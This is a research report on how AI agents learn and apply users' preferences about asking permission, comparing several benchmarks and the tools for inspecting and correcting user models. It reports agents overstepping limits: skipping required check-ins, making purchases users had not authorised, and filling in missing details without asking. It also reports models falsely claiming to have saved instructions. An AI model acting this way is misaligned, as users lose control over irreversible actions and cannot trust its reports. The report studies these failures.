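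Evidence about one kind of action may not apply to another. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play particular shoppers and decide whether an agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first or not buy it. Even when the item suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. Knowing that someone would like a product is therefore not enough to justify buying it without asking.

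Given 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, a simple classifier predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79 per cent on new cases. Such predictions could reduce unnecessary questions about cheap, returnable goods, but an error rate of about one in five is far too high for irreversible purchases.

The learned line also failed to transfer between fashion and hotel bookings. For one participant, who was also one of the researchers, a classifier choosing among the three answers was right 83 to 91 per cent of the time within the same domain but 31 to 32 per cent of the time in the other, about the same as guessing.

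Shimizu and colleagues propose a minimum check that applies to everyone, with a personal threshold learned above it. In their check, a separate model decides whether the product information answers the shopper's known concern, such as whether a shoe runs narrow. They found that people agreed most about reversibility and least about price and taste, which suggests that reversibility also belongs in the shared minimum, while price and taste fit better in personal settings.

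#### Who enforces the limit

Language models do not reliably apply such limits when left to their own judgement. Shimizu and colleagues tested 16 models under instructions that ranged from cautious to permissive. The models declined to buy non-returnable fashion items automatically in 92 per cent of cases under the most cautious wording, but in only 17 per cent under the most permissive.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, with drops of 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. Some of these pairs also differed in other ways, so the effect of reversibility alone is uncertain.

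All ten models also asked less often when they carried out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. Still, an agent's answer to "Should you ask first?" is poor evidence of whether it will ask.

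Explicit rules work better. In Pochampally's tests of three models, accuracy was between 97.3 and 100 per cent when a written policy determined the right decision. But models don't always follow rules in a prompt, as Claude Code's two missed check-ins show. When Shimizu and colleagues gave 16 models a written summary of each person's limits, all of them made unauthorised purchases less often, but they still bought automatically in 11 to 48 per cent of the cases where the person had not allowed it. Limits that matter therefore need to be enforced by software outside the language model, as Hedwig's hard constraints are.

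*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing. By default, its coding agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting any workflow. One reason for restricting writes is that an agent could otherwise edit its own configuration and change its permissions. Even if an agent has learned that a user prefers fewer questions, it should never edit that configuration without asking.

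Other proposals also restrict some actions regardless of what the agent has learned about the user. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) argues that irreversible and high-stakes decisions need human oversight even when the agent knows the user's preferences well. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) bars the agent from acting when authorisation is unknown, but allows it to ask for authorisation. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions in future work, however accurate the agent seems to be.

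#### The cost of fixed limits

The main objection to fixed limits is that they also stop harmless actions. A rule that requires approval for every deletion will interrupt the user over temporary files, and a user who sees too many such requests may stop reading them. One answer is to define limits by an action's consequences, so that the agent can delete a file it can recreate but must ask before deleting the only copy of a thesis.

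The agent can also change the action so that a mistake does less harm, which lowers the threshold for acting without approval. For example, it can move a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently, or save an email as a draft. Similarly, when LookOut could not identify a meeting time, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and let the user choose.

Within these limits, the agent can still use learned preferences, and it can safely add check-ins more readily than it removes them. If it wrongly infers that the developer wants to approve test edits, she loses a few seconds on each one, but if it wrongly infers that she no longer wants to approve emails, it may send one she cannot take back. The agent could therefore start asking about a new kind of action after one objection, but it should stop asking about emails only if she explicitly says which ones it may send.

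## How accurately current systems learn how a user wants to be helped

An agent can weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of making a mistake only if it has a roughly correct idea of what the user wants. In MemPABench, the test environment that defines the 14 interaction attributes, Li and colleagues had agents assist four simulated users over four simulated months, then tested how often the agents chose the kind of help each user wanted. With the best memory system, agents chose correctly 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for random guessing.

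### How MemPABench works

Li and colleagues divide the problem into three stages. The system first has to acquire a preference by turning the user's reactions into something it can store. When a decision comes up, it has to select the right setting, which it can do reliably only if the stored preference reaches the language model. It then has to follow that setting in its reply and actions. If the developer's assistant emails another colleague without asking, it may never have recorded her objection, may have recorded it but not retrieved it, or may have had it in the prompt and sent the email anyway.

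Each simulated user has 99 sessions with the agent. In 94 of them, a language model playing the user asks for help with a task, and the agent has 83 tools for things such as email, calendars and bookings. Each session concerns one attribute in one context, and the agent must make a choice about that attribute to finish the task. The user reacts to the choice but never names the setting. In one session, the agent texts someone on User B's behalf without asking. User B objects and asks to check messages to other people before the agent sends them.

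In the other five sessions, the user changes a preference after something goes wrong. In one, the agent handles three errands in a single reply, a cheap flight goes unbooked, and User B tells it to handle one errand at a time from then on. Li and colleagues wrote these conversations in advance so that the change would be the same for every agent. A preference that stays the same comes up in three sessions, while one that changes comes up in three sessions before the change and two after it.

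Each agent takes 28 short tests per user at the end, one for each setting, and five more just before the changes. It can access the old conversations only through its memory. In each test it must call a tool that names one of the possible settings, so Li and colleagues can compare its choice directly with the right answer. They ran every test three times.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Selection accuracy | how often the agent selects the right setting in the final tests |
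| Context sensitivity | how often it is right both at work and in personal life, for attributes where the two differ |
| Preference tracking | how often it is right both before and after a change |
| Delivered behaviour | a model judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reply and actions follow the right setting |
| Perceived behaviour | the simulated user's own rating, from 1 to 5 |

### How often agents chose the right setting

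Li and colleagues tested four memory systems, each with four language models. One was file memory, and the other three were retrieval-based: Mem0, MemOS and a simple search over stored messages. They also tested the models with no memory and with the right answer in the prompt.

| Condition | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Simple search | 49.9% |
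| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| File memory | 59.2% |
| Right answer in the prompt | 99.0% |

For a user with 28 settings, an agent with file memory gets about 17 right, compared with 14 for an agent with no memory. The gain is 9.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 15.6). The retrieval-based systems gained less than half a percentage point, so four months of the user's reactions had no detectable effect on the choices of agents using those systems.

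The models scored 99.0 per cent when the prompt contained the answer, so a failure to understand the settings can't explain their low scores without it. A more capable model may not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest selection accuracy of the four models, averaged across the memory systems (49.8 per cent), although it scored highest on a general index of ability that covered three of them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, had the highest accuracy (56.0 per cent).

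The next table shows how accuracy varies with the kind of preference, using averages of the published results for each user and model. The figures for random guessing are calculated from the number of settings each attribute has.

| Dimension | Random guessing | No memory | File memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression style | 45.8% | 57.8% | 68.7% |
| Disclosure | 44.4% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Initiative and autonomy | 46.7% | 44.8% | 59.0% |
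| Information flow | 41.7% | 35.4% | 44.3% |

File memory helped most with initiative and autonomy, where the models did slightly worse than chance without it. But an agent that is right about such preferences 59 per cent of the time shouldn't rely on its guesses to decide that an email no longer needs approval. Results also varied widely between users. With file memory, accuracy for User C ranged from 42.9 to 51.2 per cent depending on the model, while Qwen3.8-27B reached 75.0 per cent for User A.

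### Why the stored preferences did not help

Li and colleagues sampled 112 final tests for each memory system, and two AI readers judged whether the model's input contained an interaction preference that applied to the decision. With file memory, the input contained one in 60 of the 111 cases the readers could judge (54 per cent). With the three retrieval-based systems, it contained one in 7 of 334 (2 per cent). These systems mostly supplied events from earlier sessions, such as which task the agent had done and for whom.

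In at least some cases, the system had stored the user's preference but failed to retrieve it. User B did not want the agent to contact them unprompted at work, and had once objected to a reminder. All four memory systems had stored the objection. When a similar event came up in testing, the simple search returned the old reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With all three, the agent contacted User B again. With file memory, the objection was in the model's prompt, and the model stayed silent.

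Li and colleagues traced only two tests in this detail, so they can't say how often Mem0 and MemOS lose a preference at this point. The simple search keeps every message, so if a preference is missing from its results, retrieval must have failed. All three systems searched for text similar to the user's latest message, as Mem0's own example code does.

With file memory, the models also seem to have often misread or overridden the preferences they were given. File memory supplied an applicable preference in 54 per cent of cases. If the agent had chosen as reliably in those cases as it did with the answer in the prompt, and no better than an agent without memory in the rest, it would have been right about 76 per cent of the time, but it scored only 59.2 per cent. This estimate is rough, because some of the notes may have been too vague to settle the choice.

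### Preferences that spill into the wrong context

An agent can learn a preference correctly and still apply it in the wrong context. MemPABench tests this with the 18 user-attribute pairs whose settings differ between work and personal life. An agent scores only if it is right in both contexts, so one that always treats them alike scores zero. Agents with no memory scored 21.8 per cent, because their choices varied somewhat with the task. Agents with file memory scored lower, at 14.4 per cent.

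The difference could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 17.1 points to a rise of 1.4. The evidence is clearer that file memory changes the kind of mistake agents make. Agents with file memory applied one context's preference to both contexts in 26.9 per cent of the pairs, replacing the model's usual choice. Agents with no memory made the same pair of choices in 6.0 per cent. The increase appeared for every user and every model.

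User B's preference for one task at a time shows how this happens. User B expressed it in a personal session, but the notes file listed it under a heading for general rules. When User B later corrected the agent at work, the file recorded the correction as a narrow exception for closely related items. In the final work test, User B wanted the agent to handle all topics together, but three of the four models handled them one at a time in every repeat. Without memory, all four models almost always handle topics together, so the agent would probably have done better at work here without it.

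Selection accuracy can hide this problem. If an attribute has two settings and the user wants a different one in each of two contexts, an agent that uses the same setting everywhere is right in only one context. Replacing the model's usual setting with a learned preference everywhere makes the agent right in the other context but wrong in the first. The developer's assistant could make the same mistake if it learned from her build reports that she likes short explanations, and then shortened its explanation of a tenancy agreement she needed to understand in full.

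### Preferences that change

Agents with file memory were better at following changes over time. They selected the right setting both before and after a change in 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for agents with no memory and between 10.8 and 15.0 per cent for the retrieval-based systems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain over agents with no memory is 4.2 to 25.8 percentage points.

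File memory failed about three times in four, although each user had stated the new rule outright after a bad outcome. Some of these failures happened because the agent had never learned the old preference, so the score doesn't mean that the agent missed three-quarters of the changes.

Under every memory system, most wrong choices about preferences that had changed or that differed by context matched what the same model would choose with no memory. With no memory, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B most often chose the autonomous setting, the other two models most often chose to be self-directed, and none usually chose the reactive setting. All four also contacted the user unprompted in more than 80 per cent of the relevant tests. An agent built on one of these models that loses track of a user's wish to approve its actions is therefore more likely to act without asking than to ask too often.

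### Selecting a preference and carrying it out

An agent can choose the right setting and still not follow it. To measure this separately, Li and colleagues looked at tests in which the prompt contained the right setting and the agent selected it. They counted a reply as passing if the judge rated it 4 or 5. Only 60 per cent of replies passed for the five settings below, compared with 95 per cent for the other 25 settings in use.

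| Setting | What the agent has to do | Replies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | give the answer without the grounds for it | 38% |
| Terse | give the answer and at most one supporting point | 50% |
| One question at a time | ask for each missing detail in a separate turn | 61% |
| All questions at once | ask for every missing detail before acting | 74% |
| One recommendation | name a single option and no alternatives | 77% |

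On three of these settings, the agents said too much. User C, who wants terse answers at work, asked what head office requires before an expensive equipment purchase. The agent selected "terse" and planned a single compact block, but then listed six numbered steps. User C replied, "That is a lot of words for a simple policy."

On the two settings about questions, the agents mostly asked too little. For example, User D wanted a calendar reminder to drop off prints at a shop, but hadn't yet chosen a day or an arrival time. The agent selected the setting that requires it to ask for one detail at a time. It then said nothing was missing, filled in the details itself and created the entry.

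Better memory would solve only part of this problem. Putting the right answer in the prompt raised correct selections of these five settings from 33 to 96 per cent, but the share of replies that passed rose only from 24 to 59 per cent. In the first section's example, the developer's assistant could correctly identify that she wants two sentences and still write six paragraphs.

The high pass rate for the other settings is partly due to MemPABench's software. For example, once an agent selects the self-directed setting, the software holds every email until the user approves it. An ordinary assistant may have no such safeguard, so it could choose the right setting and still send the email without approval, much as Claude Code was able to break its written rules in Hedwig's test.

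### Results from three other benchmarks

#### PrefIx

In PrefIx, the earlier benchmark by the same researchers, each simulated user has a single preference, and the agent doesn't have to remember anything. Li and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 283 test cases covering 31 settings. They gave the agents a sample of past interactions containing hints about the preference and told them to infer what the user wanted. For comparison, they ran the same agents with a generic instruction and no history.

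Model judges rated how well each agent's behaviour matched the user's preference. The average rating rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5 (18.5 per cent) when agents received the user's history and an instruction to use it. The gain ranged from 4.1 per cent for Kimi K2 to 32.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Agents received the history and the instruction together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

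In PrefIx, three of the four models gained most on preferences about transparency, such as whether the user sees the parameters of a tool call. Gains on preferences about initiative were smaller. The pattern in MemPABench was almost the opposite, with file memory helping most on initiative and autonomy and barely helping on disclosure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the categories only partly overlap and a sample history in the prompt is much easier to use than notes from 99 sessions.

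#### MultiSessionCollab

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) measures whether learning a user's preferences makes an assistant more useful. Each of 100 simulated users has three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply. The user works through 20 problems, one per session, in mathematics, logic, general knowledge or medical knowledge. The user keeps a draft answer and updates it only when a reply is helpful and in the preferred form. Otherwise the user states the preference.

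After each session, a language model records in the agent's memory what the conversation revealed about the user's preferences. In later sessions, the agent reads this whole memory, and a model also picks out the parts most relevant to the current conversation. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Memory | Problems solved | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 |
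| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 |
| Reflections after each session | 46.4% | 1.96 |

Mem0 reduced the number of corrections by about a quarter in MultiSessionCollab but made no difference in MemPABench, probably because MultiSessionCollab's preferences are much easier to learn. Its users state them explicitly, repeat them whenever the agent forgets, and want the same thing in every session. With the reflections, the agent improved fastest over the first five sessions. Users still had to correct it about twice per session on average.

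Reflections helped only when the model wrote good ones. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B solved 35.2 per cent of problems with this memory and 36.2 per cent without it. After Mehri and colleagues trained it to record users' corrections more completely, it solved 39.6 per cent.

When Mehri and colleagues gave agents the users' preferences directly, the agents did about as well as those that had learned them, and sometimes worse. The researchers attribute this to extra detail in the learned notes, such as when a preference applies and how to satisfy it. That would support storing such details along with the name of a setting.

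#### AdaptArena

Most of the preferences in the third benchmark, *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026), are about content, such as means of transport, diet and brand. The benchmark gives web agents 480 tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. In one task, the agent must estimate a journey time without being told that the user cycles. It has to infer this from screenshots of the user's earlier sessions, which another agent generated by following a stated preference.

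Gemini 3 Pro completed 7.7 per cent of the tasks with no history. When it had to infer the preference from past sessions, it completed 15.6 per cent, the best result of the six models. It completed 82.9 per cent with the relevant preference in its prompt and 68.3 per cent with the user's full list of twelve preferences, so having to find the relevant entry in an accurate user model lowered its completion rate by about 15 points. This may help explain why the models in MemPABench made limited use of their notes files.

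Retrieval worked much better here than in MemPABench. The search found a relevant earlier session 71.9 per cent of the time, but agents followed the preference in only 22.5 to 29.8 per cent of tasks. Similarity search seems to find what a session was about more easily than how the user did something. A question about a journey, for example, resembles the earlier journey question in which the user's means of transport appears. Retrieval was perfect for diet and brand, but succeeded only 5 per cent of the time for whether the user saves products to a wish list or puts them in the basket.

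Like MemPABench, AdaptArena shows a gap between identifying a preference and acting on it. Even when Gemini 3 Pro acted in line with the right preference, it completed only 47.4 per cent of the tasks. MemPABench's agents fell short because they reverted to their usual way of replying, whereas AdaptArena's often clicked the wrong thing, repeated the same steps or failed to stop.

#### Why the scores cannot be ranked

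| Benchmark | Preferences per user | What the score measures | No history | With history | Preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemPABench (file memory) | 28 | right setting selected | 49.6% | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| PrefIx | 1 | judges' rating out of 5 | 3.28 | 3.88 | not tested |
| MultiSessionCollab (Llama 3.3 70B) | 3 | problems solved | 41.8% | 46.4% | similar to memory |
| AdaptArena (Gemini 3 Pro) | 12 | web tasks completed | 7.7% | 15.6% | 82.9% |

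AdaptArena's 15.6 per cent can't be compared directly with MemPABench's 59.2 per cent, because an agent can get almost half of MemPABench right by guessing, and an agent in AdaptArena also has to complete a task on a website. MultiSessionCollab's score depends heavily on how good the model is at mathematics and logic. PrefIx's 18.5 per cent is a relative increase in a rating, so it can't be compared with MemPABench's gain of 9.6 percentage points.

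### How far the results apply to real users

None of the four benchmarks tested whether an agent could learn a real person's own preferences about help. Mehri and colleagues came closest. In their study, 19 people each worked with an agent over three sessions, once with memory and once without. By the third session of coding tasks, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. But the participants acted on preferences they had adopted for the study. They also found the memory less effective when the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding, which is consistent with MemPABench's finding about contexts.

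The preferences of MemPABench's simulated users are unusually easy to infer. Whenever the agent makes the choice that a session is about, the user accepts or corrects it in words. Two people who read a sample of 112 sessions could work out the user's preference in 99.3 per cent of them. Real users often approve without reading, or fix a problem later without telling the agent, so a system that learns little from the simulated users will probably learn even less from real ones.

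The tests also make the task easier than it would be in practice. In each one, the agent is shown a choice and must pick a setting from a short list. The developer's assistant would have no such list, and would first have to recognise that emailing a colleague involves a choice about autonomy.

On the other hand, each stable preference in MemPABench comes up in only three sessions over four months. A daily user would give an assistant many more chances to learn how long replies should be, though perhaps not whether it may cancel a contract. Real users can also write their preferences into the assistant's instructions, which in MemPABench would be close to supplying the answer.

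Li and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the tests within the same four users, all based on television characters. The intervals therefore show how much the results might vary with other tests of those users, but not with other users. Four users whose preferences were closer to or further from the models' usual choices could produce quite different scores.

MemPABench's main result is selection accuracy, which needs no model judge. Reliance on a judge is a bigger problem for its results on whether agents carried out a preference, because Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and also gave both ratings. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate 418 of the tests again, and its ratings agreed fairly well with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). In PrefIx, the four models under test were also the judges. Each was unreliable on its own, but their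 average rating of preference alignment correlated well with five volunteers' ratings of 20 conversations (0.75).

### What this means for dialectic systems

None of the four benchmarks tested Honcho or any other system in which one model questions another about the user, so they do not measure how accurately dialectic user modelling learns interaction preferences. The benchmarks Plastic Labs has published mainly measure recall.

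The closest evidence comes from MultiSessionCollab, where a language model reasons about each session and writes down what it learned about the user. This covers the first half of dialectic user modelling but leaves out the questions and answers. The method did better than Mem0 with the same model, which suggests that reasoning about preferences may work better than extracting facts. But the agent also read all of this memory at the start of each session, whereas Mem0 supplied only what its search returned. That difference could explain some or all of the advantage, particularly since reading everything also distinguished file memory in MemPABench.

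Honcho might avoid the retrieval failure in MemPABench, because Hermes adds a description of the user to every prompt and can also ask Honcho a question. Asking "Does User B want to hear about this?" is a much better way to find an old objection to a reminder than searching for text similar to the latest message. But the questions Hermes sends automatically are general, so the agent would have to decide to ask this one. Honcho may also be prone to spill-over. Its peer card is for facts that hold in every context. If "handle one task at a time" ended up there, the agent would have no sign that User B meant it only for personal errands.

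Researchers could test this directly, because MemPABench connects every memory system to the agent in the same way. A fair test would compare Hermes's automatic questions with a question about the decision at hand. It would also need pauses of at least an hour between sessions, because Honcho looks for patterns only after an hour without messages. A MemPABench session takes 10 to 20 minutes, so that stage would never start if the sessions ran back to back.

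## Whether users can read, correct and delete the model

Suppose the developer's assistant has wrongly concluded that she likes it to work independently. She may want to see what the user model contains and what evidence the conclusion came from, such as the hurried "yes, go ahead" in the first session. She may also want to know what the conclusion changed, for instance whether it is why the assistant emailed her colleague, and to correct it so that the assistant behaves differently next time.

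Most systems support some of these actions (reading, correcting and deleting the model) much better than others. The table compares Honcho, the Hermes notes file USER.md, and the profile that Johann Rehberger extracted from ChatGPT in May 2025.

| What the user wants | Honcho with Hermes | USER.md | ChatGPT's inferred profile, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the statements | yes, with some effort | yes, in any text editor | only by prompting ChatGPT to reveal them |
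| Trace them to evidence | partly | no | barely |
| Know what they changed | no, only what Honcho read before answering | no | no |
| Correct them | yes, but a mistake can return | yes, from the next session | not entry by entry |

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, set out a similar aim in the 1990s. She called a user model scrutable if users could examine its contents, see how the system had arrived at them, and control the model. Her um toolkit kept a list of evidence for each item in the model and interpreted the list only when an application requested a value. Users could add evidence, and an application could give it more weight than anything the system had observed. Honcho interprets first and stores the result, so correcting a mistake also requires correcting every stored conclusion that depends on it.

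### What Honcho shows

Hermes gives its agent five tools for using Honcho, and the developer can ask the agent to use them. The profile tool returns the peer card, a list of up to 40 facts. The card is quick to read, but it leaves out most of the conclusions that Hermes also adds to the prompt.

The search tool returns stored excerpts ranked by relevance, up to 800 tokens by default and 2,000 at most, so what she sees depends on how the agent words the search. A search for "email permissions" may miss the conclusion she needs to find, that she "likes independent work". The context tool returns a fuller snapshot, with the session summary, representation, peer card and recent messages. The *Honcho* instructions also list a terminal command that shows the representations of both the user and the assistant, so she can read them without relying on the agent.

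Inspection is harder in "context" mode, where Hermes hides all five tools from the agent but still adds Honcho's material to its prompt. The user model then influences every reply, but the agent has no tool for looking it up when the developer asks about it.

People who use an app built on Honcho may have no access to their user model. Honcho's web dashboard lets the company that runs the app search a person's messages and query that person's representation, but users see only what the company chooses to show them. Honcho can issue a key restricted to one person's data, so a company could let users view their own data without exposing anyone else's.

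#### Tracing a conclusion

According to Honcho's *Changelog*, applications have been able since version 3.2.0 to see which other conclusions a conclusion is based on and how many times Honcho has derived it. Honcho already stored this information but left it out of its responses.

The same release fixed a serious fault in the Dreamer, the stage that looks for patterns, which had been saving conclusions with made-up source IDs. Honcho now removes IDs that don't match a real source and rejects a conclusion if too few sources remain. It doesn't check whether those sources support the conclusion.

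The listed sources also don't lead back to the developer's own messages. Conclusions that restate a message have an empty list of sources. Plastic Labs describes links from conclusions to messages as a later addition, but the notes for three further releases don't list them.

That gap matters because, as of version 3.2.2, the Deriver, the stage that first turns messages into conclusions, has instructions to treat the details of a proposal as stated by the user if she accepts it. If the assistant writes, "I'll update the tests and skip the review, all right?" and the developer types "yes, go ahead", Honcho could record that she said she wanted no review. She would have to search the old messages to find out that the words were the assistant's.

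#### Knowing what a conclusion changed

An application can ask Honcho to return evidence along with an answer about the user. This evidence is a list of the conclusions and messages that the Dialectic agent read and the tools it called. Honcho compiles the list from its record of what the agent accessed, so a language model cannot invent entries.

According to the changelog, the list is too long because it includes everything the agent read, whether or not the answer used it. If the list contains both the email objection and the conclusion about independent work, the developer can't tell which one shaped the answer. It also covers only Honcho's answer, which is one part of the prompt that the assistant's own model uses to determine what to do. To find out whether one conclusion made a difference, someone would have to remove it and rerun the request, preferably several times, because a language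 model's replies vary even when the input is the same.

### Correcting Honcho

Nous Research tells the agent to delete conclusions only to remove personally identifying information, such as an address, because it says Honcho "self-heals" incorrect ones. The Dreamer, which resolves contradictions, probably does this.

The exception for PII makes sense on this view, because an accurate home address doesn't contradict anything and so there is no reason for the Dreamer to remove it. When the Dreamer removes a conclusion, Honcho can still keep a copy in a record called Representation History. Deleting the conclusion directly erases that copy too, according to Honcho's *Delete Conclusion*.

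The limit is guidance for the Hermes agent, but Honcho's own interface deletes any conclusion by ID, whatever the reason. The guidance is not a general rule for Hermes, since Nous Research's *Memory Providers* lists tools for updating and deleting Mem0's facts without any such restriction. An agent that follows the guidance might decline to delete a conclusion that is merely wrong. The developer would then have to delete it through Honcho's interface, where she can find its ID by listing her conclusions.

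She has several ways to make a correction, and each leaves something behind.

| What the developer does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant it is wrong | Honcho stores her message and derives a new conclusion | the old conclusion, until the Dreamer resolves the conflict |
| Replaces the peer card | the short profile | the conclusions behind the old entry |
| Deletes the conclusion | that conclusion | its premises and the original messages |
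| Deletes the Honcho session | its messages and the conclusions that restate them | anything Honcho derived from those conclusions |
| Deletes the whole workspace | everything in it | nothing |

The easiest way to correct the model is to tell the assistant, but the correction may take a long time to work because the Dreamer runs only occasionally. An application can start a run immediately through the interface, but the Dreamer may still miss the conflict.

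Plastic Labs recommends replacing the peer card to correct it. The new card overwrites the old one, so anyone fixing one entry has to resubmit all the others. The Dreamer may then restore the mistake when it updates the card from the conclusions it still has. The developer can prevent this by switching off automatic updates, but then the card won't change when the user's preferences do.

With Hermes's default settings, Honcho may also hold two cards about the user. It can keep its own card about a person and a separate card for each participant who observes that person, in this case the assistant. Correcting one card does not change the other.

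Deleting a conclusion is faster and permanent. But if Honcho still stores the statement that she approved the test edits at once, the Dreamer can draw the same wrong inference from it again.

Deleting the session works worst of all, because it removes the messages but keeps the conclusions Honcho derived from them. Honcho's *Deleting Data* calls this the most common surprise and explains that the conclusions are kept because they may draw on several sessions. By default, Hermes uses one Honcho session per working directory, however often the user restarts the program. If the developer did all her work in one folder, deleting that session would erase both her exact words about email and the hurried approval, but leave the false pattern Honcho derived from the approval. She can't delete only the approval, because Honcho does not delete individual messages.

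The most reliable correction is therefore for the developer to delete the false conclusion, add an accurate one ("Wants to approve every email before it goes out"), and check the peer card for the same mistake. She should expect to check again after the Dreamer has run.

### A notes file

All of this is much simpler with USER.md, which is short enough to read in about a minute. The developer can open the file and change a line, or edit or delete an entry in Hermes's timeline of everything it has learned.

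Nous Research also offers a setting called write approval to address the complaint that "the agent saved a wrong assumption about me". When it is on, Hermes waits for the user's consent before saving anything. By default, write approval is off, and Hermes reports changes made by its background review with only a short line such as "Memory updated". A more detailed setting adds a preview of the text.

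Users can also use the file to check the assistant's claims about what it remembers. Language models, especially small ones, sometimes reply "I'll remember that" without saving anything. If the developer asks Hermes to get her approval before sending emails and it replies this way, she can look in the file to see whether it saved the instruction.

An entry usually has no date or source, so a wrong assumption looks the same as something the user said. A correction also doesn't take effect until the next session, and on messaging platforms a single session can run for weeks unless the user starts a new one.

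If the developer also uses Honcho, Hermes copies what it writes in its notes to Honcho, so a mistake can exist in both places. Correcting USER.md in a text editor would not be enough if Honcho had already drawn conclusions from the original line.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT shows users their saved memories in its settings and lets them delete individual ones. In 2025 it also inferred a profile from past chats, but Rehberger could read that profile only by prompting the model to print it. The profile's entries did not link to the conversations behind them.

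Users could therefore correct an inference only by contradicting it in a chat, which might not change the profile, or by stopping ChatGPT from using past chats altogether. If they chose the second option because they objected to one of the 15 response preferences, they would lose the accurate ones as well.

The newer prose profile is pleasant to read, but a sentence that draws on several conversations is harder to trace to its sources than a list entry. If ChatGPT wrote that the developer "prefers to delegate routine work and values brief updates", she would have to separate the two inferences before checking either.

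### Reading the language model itself

Honcho, USER.md and ChatGPT's profile all store text about the user. A language model can also make inferences about the user that appear in no text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that displays some of these inferences while the user chats.

TalkTuner predicts a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads the conversation. It does this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers. A dashboard beside the chat shows the most likely value for each attribute, with a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent.

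The user can also change the reading. If she clicks the arrow beside "male", TalkTuner sets the confidence to 100 per cent, marks the value as pinned and regenerates the reply. It changes the reply by altering the model's internal numbers, without adding an instruction to the prompt. A label then shows that the answer has changed, and she can unpin the value.

This shows the user directly how a different user model would change the reply, which Honcho and USER.md do not. In the dashboard's user study, people valued seeing the model's internal state. The dashboard helped them notice biased behaviour, and they felt more in control. These findings are mostly about people's experience of a prototype. They do not establish that people would keep checking such a display after months of use, or that their corrections would improve the replies.

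The confidence value is also easy to misread. It measures how strongly the probe detects an attribute, but the model may not use that information in a particular reply. Pushing the model towards "male" by pinning that attribute changes the answer, which is good evidence that the attribute can affect answers but weaker evidence that the model's original guess affected the original answer.

TalkTuner's probes read demographic attributes, and nobody has shown that similar probes could read a user's autonomy preference. The memory systems that Plastic Labs, Nous Research and OpenAI have built since TalkTuner all store user models as text. One obstacle to using probes is that an assistant such as Hermes often uses a language model through another company's API, which returns the model's text but not its internal activations.

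### Why a readable profile can still mislead

Users can read a text model without special tools. The developer can understand "Wants to approve emails before they go out" at once, but nobody could understand Hedwig's 13 numerical weights that easily. For many users, a short notes file is probably the best option available. But reading the text only tells her what the system stored, and the assistant's behaviour can differ from it in several ways.

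The language model may act on a trait that nobody wrote down. Suppose USER.md says only that the developer wants short explanations. If the model also infers from her phrasing that she has little formal education, it may leave out technical details she needs, and she would find nothing about her education in the file to correct. This is plausible because TalkTuner's probes recovered such attributes from ordinary conversation.

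The language model may also ignore the profile, as Claude Code did with its written rules in Hedwig's test, or apply an accurate entry too widely, as agents did in MemPABench. A user who sees a correct profile and a bad reply may conclude that the profile needs rewording, even though no wording would fix the problem.

The wording can make a guess look more certain than it is. Honcho's *Create Conclusions* defines conclusions as "logical certainties", although they also include patterns with varying levels of confidence. In one of Plastic Labs' examples, a user often mentions deadlines and rarely mentions hobbies, so Honcho might conclude that they are short of time or focused on their career. But the user may mention deadlines more often than hobbies because they use the assistant for work.

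#### The cost of reviewing

Correction also depends on someone reading the user model. Honcho's Dreamer runs only after at least 50 new conclusions, so a careful user would have at least that many to check each time. At five seconds each, 50 conclusions take about four minutes. If she spends 30 seconds tracing each one to its evidence, they take 25 minutes, which is probably more time than she loses to the assistant's mistakes in most weeks.

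Asking users to approve each change to the model splits the work of reviewing it into small decisions, but it adds prompts to a session that may already have many. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. Users are unlikely to read an entry like "User prefers autonomous work" more carefully than those testers read the command, and a wrong entry can affect every later session.

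A system could reduce the burden by asking users to review only the entries where a mistake matters. Users can correct an entry that shortens replies when they notice a problem, but the assistant should point out one that removes a check-in before it takes effect. It could do this when the entry would first apply: "You approved similar edits, so I'm not asking about this one. Should I keep doing that?" Commands for inspecting and revoking learned preferences, such as Hedwig's, would still be useful afterwards, but only to users who suspect that something is wrong.

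### Rights under EU data-protection law

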